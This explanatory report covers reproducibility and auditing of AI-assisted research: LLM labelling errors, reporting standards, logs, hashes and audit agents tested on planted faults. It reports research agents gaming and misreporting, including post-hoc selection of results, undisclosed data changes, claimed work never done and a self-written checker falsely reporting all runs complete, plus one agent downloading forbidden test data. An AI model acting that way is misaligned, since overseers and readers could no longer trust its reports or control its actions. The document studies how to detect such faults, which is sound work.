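
### How prompts and models change a finding

A very accurate model can still produce a false finding if its errors affect one group more than another. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 sentences from Conservative manifestos with 1,000 from Labour ones, and 30% of each set concern the economy. The model's only errors are 50 Conservative sentences that it wrongly labels as economic. It is 97.5% accurate, but the researcher sees 35% of Conservative sentences labelled as economic and 30% of Labour ones, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.02).

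In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, then with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. A conclusion counted as wrong if an effect appeared only with the model's labels, appeared only with the human labels, or changed direction between the two.

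The researchers gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. They found wrong conclusions in 31% of cases for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. Random conclusions would have been wrong in 62.5% of cases. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

Baumann and colleagues call such errors LLM hacking, whether or not the researcher intends them. The name comes from p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher could similarly choose a model and prompt to get a desired result. For 94.4% of hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For 68.3% of real effects, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. These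 figures are high partly because there were at least 90 combinations per task. With only the seven best models, the 94.4% figure fell to 69.7%.

Prompt wording made little difference on average. Adding examples or more detail accounted for less than 1% of the variation the researchers could explain. The danger is that someone could try many prompts and report the one that gave the answer they wanted.

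Teams that screen studies can also go wrong when they choose a prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four reviews and found an average recall of 83.6% and an average precision of 18.5%. The prompts with the best F1 score, a common measure that combines recall and precision, had a recall of 72.2%. A team that chose its prompt by F1 score would have missed more than a quarter of the relevant records.

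Luck can also make a prompt look good. Suppose all 515 prompts have a true recall of 84% and make independent errors on a test with 50 relevant records. At least one of them will almost certainly find 48 or more, which would make its recall look like 96% or higher. Real prompts tend to make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the chosen prompt still needs to be tested on records that weren't used to choose it. The team that used GPT-4o refined its prompts on 1,045 records and then measured recall on others.

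Human labels gave the best protection against error in Baumann and colleagues' tests. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. A low false positive rate is not enough by itself, since purely random labels had a rate of 8% but missed 93% of real effects. However, using 1,000 human labels alone also gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

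This seems to conflict with the example of the 10,000 abstracts, where the model's labels made the estimate more precise. The model in that example was right 92% of the time. Many of Baumann and colleagues' tasks were much harder, and poor labels contain little information for a correction to use.

The error rates may not apply to current models, since GPT-4o and the others are old by late 2026. They also depend on a strict cut-off. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near this threshold but also occurred far from it, so a very small p-value from model labels is not enough protection against them.

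### What review authors have to report

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they test. The most detailed guidance for systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas and Hair presented it in April 2026 at *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, a National Academies webinar on updating the standards for systematic reviews. They said the first version came out in September 2024, and that three papers replaced it in summer 2025 and had been updated twice since.

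The third paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable with a brief disclosure to not acceptable. Flemyng reports that its current advice for all tools based on language models is to "proceed with mitigations". Under this advice, reviewers either have people verify the output or validate the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair list screening, data extraction and quality assessment as uses that need validation. Human checking is enough when the tool drafts text or translates a search query.

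The joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues supports RAISE on behalf of Cochrane and three other organisations that publish or support reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar. For each use, they should report:

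- the tool's name, version and date of use
- its purpose and the stages of the review it affected
- why its use is justified, including evidence of its performance and any validation for this review
- the steps they took to verify its output, with prompts, outputs, data and code where practical
- any interests they have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations and their possible effect on the review

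The statement also refers authors to PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews. Under the 2020 version, authors should describe any automation tools they used to select studies, collect data or assess bias. According to the notes to its flow diagram, they should also report how many records people excluded and how many the tools excluded. Holst points out that an existing extension, PRISMA-AI, mainly covers reviews about AI, not reviews that use AI as a tool. He therefore proposes another extension, PRISMA-trAIce, with items on how people and the AI worked together and how the authors evaluated the AI's performance. Journals do not currently require the proposed extension.

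Flemyng says there is no consensus on how well a tool has to perform, or on how confident reviewers have to be about its performance. An author could therefore report only that "a researcher checked a sample of the exclusions", which would leave readers unable to judge the result. Readers need to know how many records the tool excluded, how many relevant ones it kept, how many exclusions people re-checked, how they chose them, and how many turned out to be relevant. If an author reports that the tool excluded 9,500 records and kept 100 relevant ones, and that people re-checked 300 exclusions at random and found none relevant, a reader can calculate that recall may be as low as 52%.

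## What should be recorded so that others can check the work?

Re-running a process, re-checking its conclusion and assigning responsibility for it require different records. For example, the figures that a review team should report about its screening tool don't allow someone else to run the tool again or find out who on the team approved the exclusions. A team that keeps logs may have enough information for only one of these purposes.

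### What each purpose requires

To re-run a process, others need the exact input, the full prompt, the model version and settings, and any code that connects the model to its data. Authors often leave out the exact version. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which tried to reproduce software-engineering studies based on commercial models, found that few specified a fixed model version. Settings that seem trivial can matter too. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own experiment and concluded that a time limit in their software was the most likely cause of a failure they could no longer reproduce. Models that generate long reasoning can exceed such a limit and appear unreachable.

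Re-checking a conclusion requires less information about the model and more about the evidence. A checker needs the input and output, the passages the model retrieved, its tool calls and their results, and any code and data behind a number. She also needs the discarded runs. Ding and colleagues list selecting results afterwards from many attempts as one way a research agent's claim can fail. If the editor ran the manuscript five times, got 6, 4, 6, 7 and 6, and saved only the 4, a checker would not know that the average was 5.8.

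Records should show who chose the tool, who read the output, what they changed and who approved the result, so that people can assign responsibility. Without them, each person involved can later say that someone else made the decision. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes strict rules for these roles from a project at Idaho National Laboratory, which used AI agents to write test cases for software that simulates tritium in fusion reactors. The person who directs the agent counts as the author of everything it produces, and a different person has to review that output. An AI reviewer may help but cannot replace the second person.

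The table applies the list to the manuscript that received a 4.

| Record | What the editor would save | Mainly needed for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The PDF and the text that the software extracted from it | Re-running, re-checking | Nobody can tell whether the model received the appendix with the power calculation |
| Prompt | The editor's words and the vendor's standing instructions | Re-running | A request for a "strict" review may explain the low score, but nobody can find out |
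| Model version and settings | The dated version, effort setting, and time and length limits | Re-running | A second run may use a different model with the same name |
| Tool calls | Every search and calculation, with its result | Re-running, re-checking | The objection about earlier work may or may not have followed a search |
| Retrieved passages | Copies of the abstracts that the search returned | Re-checking | A new search returns different abstracts |
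| Code | The script that extracts the text and stores the score | Re-running, re-checking | A bug that cuts off long manuscripts goes unnoticed |
| Output | The score and both paragraphs, unedited | Re-checking, responsibility | The author has nothing specific to dispute |
| Discarded runs | All the scores, in order | Re-checking | The 4 may be the lowest of five |
| Human edits and approvals | The editor's changes, name, date and decision | Responsibility | The author cannot tell which criticisms the editor agrees with |

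The table does not include the model's hidden reasoning. The editor should save any summary of it she receives, but she can re-run the process, check both objections and sign the letter without one.

### Why a second run may not match

An editor with all of these records could still get a different answer from the same model. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the text should be the same every time.

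*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, a setting expected to make outputs repeatable. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, at this setting and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

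The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of the numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. On a server that runs a language model, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together, including those from other users. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

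Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that do the arithmetic so that they add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method. A journal could therefore have exact repetition if it ran its own model and accepted the delay. With a commercial service, exact repetition depends on whether the provider offers it.

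Exact repetition is useful mainly for testing whether a log is genuine. If the journal claims that a certain model gave a certain text in response to a certain prompt, and a second run produces exactly the same text, the claim is almost certainly true. The match is not evidence that the score of 4 is right, because the second run repeats any mistake in the first. The editor would learn more about how stable the score is from ten runs that are allowed to vary.

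### After the model is withdrawn

Re-running the work also requires access to the model. OpenAI gave notice in *Deprecations* on 1 October 2026 that it would make the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 inaccessible on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. After that, readers of a paper that cites the full version name will know which model was used but won't be able to run it. OpenAI will also close its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, so a researcher who recorded only a stored prompt's identifier should copy out the wording before then.

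Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that when the company retires models, "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a model back later, but an author who appeals a decision next year can't use weights in the company's archive.

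Many studies depend on such models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that counted more than 4,600 peer-reviewed studies evaluating language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. About 66% of the models in those studies were ChatGPT or related OpenAI models. In the attempt to reproduce software-engineering studies, withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to language models. The other problems were much the same as in other research in the field.

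*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* describes an audit in which researchers asked the provider for each model they had used in their own experiment. For retired models, the server returned an error code meaning "gone" and the retirement date. The paper concludes that nobody can re-examine these models, including gemma3:12b, which had come second in its ranking. That conclusion holds for models whose weights are secret, but it is probably too pessimistic for gemma3:12b. Google publishes the Gemma 3 weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, though the results might differ slightly from those of the closed service.

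Most of the records in the table are still useful once the model is no longer available. A new reader can use the manuscript, the extracted text, the retrieved abstracts and the output to check both objections against the paper as well as the editor could. She can also run the saved code on the saved data, and the discarded scores and the editor's approval mean the same as before. The prompt and settings lose most of their value, because sending the prompt to a newer model would only produce a second opinion.

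Counterfactual tests are the only checks that cannot be added once the model is unavailable. If the journal wants to know whether its tool responds to sample size, it has to run the tool on manuscripts with altered sample sizes before then and save the results. It could also choose a model with public weights and save both the weights and the software that runs the model, so that the tests can be run later.

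### What a hash proves

Records are useful only if people can trust that nobody has changed them. The usual safeguard is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 64 characters. Its hash of the character 4 begins with 4b227777, and its hash of 5 begins with ef2d127d. Nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash as a given one, so if two hashes match, the files are the same.

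The editor could save the manuscript, the prompt and all the outputs in one file and print the file's hash in the rejection letter. If the author appeals a year later, the journal gives the file to an independent person, who recomputes the hash. If it matches the one in the letter, nobody has altered the file since the letter was sent.

A matching hash does not show that the log is true or complete. An editor who invented the output, or left out four of the five runs, would still get a valid hash if she did so before sending the letter. The protection also depends on someone else having a copy of the hash. If the journal keeps it only on its own server, anyone who alters the log can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

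Each new entry in a log can include the hash of the one before. Changing an early entry then changes every later hash, so anyone who has a recent hash can detect the change. No later entry contains the hash of the newest one, so the chain alone does not protect it. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, found this gap in their own system, where they could alter one byte at the end of the chain and both of their audits still passed. They added a marker that fixes the end of the chain in place and a test that tampers with that byte.

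### Packaging an AI interaction

Standards for recording provenance are older than today's language models. PROV, from the web standards body W3C, describes a file's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the journal's case, the manuscript and the score are entities, the scoring run is an activity, and the editor and the software are agents. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general standards like this do not specify how to represent prompts, rejected suggestions or a person's check of an output.

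Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, propose treating AI interactions as research objects, an existing term for packages that keep a study's data, code and documentation together. Each package should contain at least the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts and log, the outputs, and a record of human edits.

Their demonstration, from April 2026, shows how to draft a literature review. The researcher first reads the papers and writes notes on each one in a fixed format. A language model then groups the papers and drafts text from the notes alone, following instructions to mark any claim the notes do not support. The software saves the draft, a checklist that links claims to sources, and a log with hashes of the notes, prompts and responses. A one-page "inspection card" lists the main facts, such as the temperature of 0.2, the limit of 1,200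 tokens and what the authors checked. Everything goes into an RO-Crate, a folder with a machine-readable file that describes each item's role and links the outputs to the process that produced them.

A reviewer can use this package to trace a sentence in the draft back to the notes and read the original paper. It is less suitable for a re-run because the sample card gives a class of model (LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and a type of interface, but not the exact model version or the service that ran it. Readers also have to trust the card's statement that the authors verified every claim. Binkyte and colleagues present the design as a proposal and have not tested it with reviewers.

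### A rule that stopped the project

Zhou and Yu's design, from August 2026, also records what the researchers promised to do before they saw the results. They call this freezing. A manifest lists every protocol document, source file, script and ledger with its SHA-256 hash, and a separate program recomputes each hash. Researchers can change the rules afterwards only by adding an entry to a list of amendments, and each entry records whether the person proposing the change had already seen relevant results. Failed checks stay in the record. A script inserts every number in the final paper from a registered source.

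They applied the design to one of their own projects, a study of how two provinces' guidelines for science funding had changed. The frozen rules included a test, NG-H1, to decide whether the project could claim to have confirmed its hypothesis. A program ran the test once, against a baseline that the people running the project had never read. The result was TRUE, which under the rule meant "No-Go". The team withdrew the claim, started no new work sessions and left the text of the protocol unchanged.

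Without the frozen rule, the team could have called the test preliminary or adjusted the threshold, and readers would probably never have known. This is good evidence that a record made in advance can constrain the people who made it. But it is a single case, and the same team wrote the rules, ran the project and reported on both. Zhou and Yu report only the yes-or-no result, so readers can't judge whether NG-H1 was a sensible test. They don't claim that their method improved the research.

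Their figures also show that a complete record may establish little. All 167 claims in their register had at least one piece of evidence attached, but when they examined a random sample of 30, they judged the evidence sufficient for only 10. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 17% to 53%, and even at the upper end, nearly half the claims would lack enough support. Software can easily check that a claim links to a source, but a reader still has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

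### Tying beliefs to evidence

In most agents' logs, it is hard to find where the agent gave up one explanation for another. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that an AI system record its main intermediate claims and the grounds for them as it works, so that nobody has to reconstruct a plausible derivation afterwards. In July 2026, Takahara and Mizoguchi turned a similar idea into software called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*.

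The agent registers each hypothesis with a testable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence and explaining the change. If the evidence is a calculation, the agent must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the software records the evidence but leaves the probability unchanged. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. It can shelve a hypothesis it cannot test further. The software adds every step to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one.

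Takahara and Mizoguchi tried this on questions about why a simulation favours certain crystal structures for certain compounds. The agent gave one hypothesis a probability of 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a piece of evidence, and so declared it refuted. By Bayes' rule, the agent had treated that evidence as about 2.8 times more likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true. A materials scientist can open the entry and ask whether the evidence deserves that much weight, which is a much more specific question than whether the agent reasoned well.

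They also compared three runs under the protocol with three runs of an agent that only made and revised plans. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's classified steps, and none of those steps revised beliefs. The comparison was bound to favour the protocol, because the protocol's tools record every revision, while a language model had to look for revisions in the planning agent's free text.

The main weakness is that the agent states its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended in doubt, and Takahara and Mizoguchi admit that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough. They suggest automatic checks or an independent auditor. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a final step in which the agent rereads all its hypotheses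 and evidence before it submits an answer, but the same model does the rereading. Also, no log can replace a test that uses altered data.

### Confidentiality, anonymity and length

A full log of a peer review contains an unpublished manuscript and possibly the reviewer's name. The journal can keep the log itself while the provider keeps nothing, as AAAI did, and can show different parts to different people. Binkyte and colleagues suggest levels of access, with settings and hashes for an ordinary reviewer and redacted logs for a trusted auditor. The manuscript's author has a good claim to see more of the log for her own paper than either of them, since she wrote the confidential manuscript. Before showing it to her, the journal would mainly have to remove reviewers' names and any text from other people's submissions.

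A hash can stand in for a secret text, but only if the text is hard to guess. If the journal published the hash of the score alone, anyone could compute the hashes of the numbers from 1 to 10 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the score before hashing prevents this. Zhou and Yu keep a list of sensitive words that must not appear in exported files, and they leave that list out of their hashed inventory because someone could guess its contents in the same way.

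Protecting anonymity can also destroy useful information. For anonymous review, Binkyte and colleagues remove times, file paths and service names from their logs. Without the times, a reader can't tell whether the editor approved the review after an hour or after ten seconds, and the missing service names make a re-run harder. Replacing names with consistent codes loses less information, because readers can still see whether the same person wrote and approved something. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) does this for a notebook that people and AI agents share. It publishes the history of changes under pseudonyms and leaves out project titles and descriptions. One of its authors owns the company that develops the notebook.

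Researchers may also avoid keeping records that could embarrass them. Binkyte and colleagues cite research suggesting that authors are trusted less when they disclose AI use, so a scientist who publishes every prompt may be trusted less than one who publishes none.

Storage is a minor problem for a journal. At 5 megabytes per paper, the records for all 22,977 papers that AAAI's system reviewed would take about 115 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Agents that work for hours produce far more data. Bhave and colleagues found that raw logs quickly burdened the shared code repository, and they suggest keeping recent logs in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. Simplifying a log, unlike compressing it, may remove details that a later critic needs.

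Long logs are harder to read than to store. At 250 words a minute, a log of 50,000 words takes more than three hours to read. Bhave and colleagues found that summaries written by a model shortened or obscured the agent's actual decisions, so they now recommend instructions that tell the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. Agents also overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so the researchers prefer to save the raw log with a small program that runs automatically whenever someone submits code. A summary is safest when each statement points to a place in the full log.

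Even a carefully organised record can be unusable. Zhou and Yu prepared a set of cards so that a person could judge whether claims had enough evidence. The cards passed every automatic comparison with their source, but they contained unfilled placeholders and file locations where the reader needed values and quotations, so nobody could use them to reach a decision. The team withdrew the cards and now requires a reviewer who knows nothing about the project to make a judgement from one card before anyone else receives the set.

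## Do such records help people find errors?

Keeping a record takes effort, which is worthwhile only if somebody can use the record to catch mistakes. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in AI-written research and comparing what auditors find with and without the logs. Most of these auditors are also language models, because hardly anyone will read three hours of logs for every paper.

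### Four faults in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. They tested the systems for four faults using a puzzle they had invented, which could not have been in the underlying models' training data.

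One of the faults is choosing results after seeing the test scores. Researchers normally train a method on one part of the data, tune it on a second part (the validation data) and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. A reader of the finished paper would see only the one good result, not the other four experiments.

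The systems also changed the data. In another experiment, the researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a method that had learned the right rule would score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used part of the dataset or generated a new one, rather than training on the test data, and some of the papers didn't mention this.

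Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a separate prompt for each fault. For each fault, they asked the auditor whether it was present in each of 200 research projects. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
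| Inappropriate benchmark selection | The system tests its method on conveniently easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | Test data gets into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | The system reports the most flattering measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | The system tries several versions on the test data and reports the best | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | | 51.4% | 74.0% |

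The auditor was practically guessing when it had only the paper. The logs and code helped most in detecting data leakage, which an auditor can often see in the lines of code that split the data.

An accuracy of 74% is still low for practical use. The auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At a conference where 100 of 1,000 papers have a fault, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three in four flags would be wrong. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

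The test was also easier than real auditing in one respect. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own output, so the researchers inserted them by hand and altered the logs to match. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss faults that do not appear in a log.

### Checking claims against a trace

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested a record designed for auditing. Their research agent saves a checkpoint after every tool query, with the result and the conversation so far, and keeps every version of its code. A second language model, the audit agent, can search these files and answer questions about them.

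The agent had built a program that classifies variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the agent's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating an effect, changing a sample size or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

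They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision (here the share of flagged claims that really were corrupted) with recall (the share of corrupted claims that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. If 25 claims should be flagged, an auditor that flags 24 of them and one other claim has 96% precision and 96% recall, for an F1 of 0.96. One that flags only four claims, all correctly, has perfect precision but 16% recall, for an F1 of 0.28.

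With the trace, the auditor's F1 was 0.965. With the report alone it was 0.268.

The trace clearly helped, but the gap between an F1 of 0.268 with the report alone and 0.965 with the trace partly reflects how the scoring treats caution. Half of the claims were corrupted, so an auditor that flagged all 50 without reading them would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The auditor with the report alone scored far below that, probably because it seldom flagged anything and often answered "uncertain", which is a sensible response to a claim it can't check.

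The test also covers only one kind of error. Queen and colleagues corrupted the claims and left the trace unchanged, so an auditor could catch each false claim by finding the original statement. If the agent makes a mistake in the research and reports it faithfully, the claim and the trace agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Audit agents helped find some mistakes of that kind. In a study of immune cells, the research agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family, which makes no biological sense. In a study of proteins, an audit agent found that the research agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which it did so. The researchers returned to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds.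 Without checkpoints, they would have had to start over or abandon the study. Nobody knows how many other faults the audits missed.

### When the evidence is there but hard to find

Queen and colleagues ran the same test on the records of two other systems, the research agent Kosmos and a general coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on both, although the records often contained the evidence it needed.

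One corrupted claim about the Kosmos study gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The summary of the dataset didn't give the true figure but pointed to another file that did, and only three of six auditors noticed the error. Another corrupted claim gave the rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star as 34% instead of 43%. The true rate was in the output of a notebook, not in the main table of results, and five of nine auditors found the error.

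In its original report, the coding agent warned that it had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. When the researchers deleted this warning, all three auditors missed the deletion. To notice it, an auditor had to combine information from several experiments.

So even a complete record can fail to help readers find errors. If the editor in the earlier example saves each of her five scores in a separate file, among hundreds of others, an auditor may read the file with the 4 and never learn about the rest. Listing all five on one line would prevent this. Queen and colleagues designed both the test and the record that did best in it, and each system's report contained different claims. But they checked that differences in the difficulty of the corruptions could not explain the whole result.

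### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

Whether people also find more errors is less certain. Queen and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers an AI-generated paper about predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Language models had proposed 75 errors for it, and Queen's team kept 36 after removing the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could have found in the time available. Each participant had an hour to list as many problems as possible.

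Eight people were randomly assigned to two groups of four. One group had the paper and the code, and the other also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

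The difference is large, but the groups are very small. Even if everyone with an audit agent had outperformed everyone without one, random assignment alone would produce that split one time in 70. The system's developers also ran the test themselves.

A more serious problem is that the group with the better record also had an AI assistant, while the group with the paper and code was forbidden to use any AI tools. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the assistant. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI coding tool.

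People with an audit agent still found only about one in ten of the planted errors. Of their 33 reports, 19 did not match a planted error, and the study does not show how many of these were false alarms and how many were real faults that nobody had planted.

### False claims and claims nobody can check

Auditors can be checked against known answers when errors are planted, but in ordinary research they have to decide which claims are wrong, and sometimes the record doesn't contain enough to decide. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims that are wrong from claims that the record is insufficient to judge. They developed XCIENTIST, a research agent that stores links between its sources, designs, code and results.

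They call a mismatch between a claim and its support "claim drift" if the claim is still presented as supported. A research agent may revise its plan many times, and this is fine as long as it also updates its claims. Wang and colleagues check three relations:

- **Evidence to idea:** Do the cited sources say what the agent attributes to them? They may have found an effect only under special conditions that the agent leaves out.
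- **Idea to implementation:** Did the agent run the method it describes? It may have planned to add a part to an existing model and then replaced the whole model.
- **Experiment to claim:** Do the results support the conclusion? The agent may credit one component with an improvement when it tested only the complete system.

Wang and colleagues used an AI auditor to check claims made by XCIENTIST and three other research agents on three computing tasks. The auditor labelled each claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable for every relation that applied to it. The main measure was the combined rate of drifted and unverifiable claims. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% and were lower than the other systems' in all nine comparisons.

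The combined rate is easy to misread because it counts claims the auditor could not verify as well as confirmed mismatches. For one task, InternAgent-1.5 had a rate of 100% on whether it had run the methods it described, because the auditor could not verify any of the 16 claims, though it confirmed no mismatches. Adding up the published counts across all tasks and relations gives a clearer picture.

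| System | Claims checked, counted once per relation | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Unverifiable claims that a later review found mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 16 |

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, XCIENTIST's advantage came mostly from having far fewer claims that the auditor could not verify.

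In the later review, GPT-6 Astra searched for more evidence, including on the web, and reassessed all 198 unverifiable claims. Of the 172 claims from the three other systems, it found support for 113, confirmed a mismatch in 34 and could not settle 25. Readers who treat unverifiable claims as false would therefore usually be wrong, but those who ignore them would miss most of the mismatches.

XCIENTIST's developers designed the audit, and their system stores exactly the links that the audit looks for. The systems also made different claims, so the table is not a fair comparison of the quality of their research. It does suggest that agents leave fewer uncheckable claims when their developers plan for an audit.

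### What reading the traces reveals

An auditor can also examine how an agent worked, even if every claim in its report is accurate. Ríos-García and colleagues analysed 626 traces from research agents in eight areas, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution or inferring the layout of an electrical circuit. A language model labelled the steps in these traces and drew links between them, for instance from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it bore on. The researchers then searched for patterns in these links.

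In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence and never used it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without testing it. In 26%, it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence. Readers could not have seen this from the final answers alone, because an agent can ignore half of its evidence and still answer correctly.

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Longer traces are therefore more likely to count. If an agent had a 10% chance of ignoring each result, a trace with five results would have a 41% chance of containing an unused one, and a trace with 15 would have a 79% chance. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models and the one that made the most tool calls, had the highest rate (81%), while GPT-OSS-120B had a rate of 35%. The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis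 is correct has nothing to revise. It is more telling that between 8% and 24% of traces, depending on the model, contained a contradiction that the agent never addressed.

The third model was GPT-4o, and all three are old by late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled all the traces, including its own. Its instructions were to leave out any link it was unsure about, which could make some evidence look unused and raise the 68%. A result may also have influenced an agent that never mentioned it, just as a hint can affect an answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

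Newer agents have serious faults too. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports on nine agents that each attempted 15 open research problems. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, had proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for success. For each problem, the agents received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with code and logs. They knew the conditions in advance, including that every number had to match an entry in the logs.

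None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty and accuracy part of the test. In 90, the paper didn't match the code or the planned procedure. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. One breach was enough to fail, so these counts include submissions with a single fault. In 128 submissions, required records such as a dated plan or complete training logs were missing or inadequate.

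Lee and colleagues read 64 of the traces themselves. In 58 they found that the agent had been too lenient when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program ran them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from that same program, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never taken place. Comparing the plan with the list of runs revealed the omission, which the checker's report alone would not have shown.

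### Who audits the auditor?

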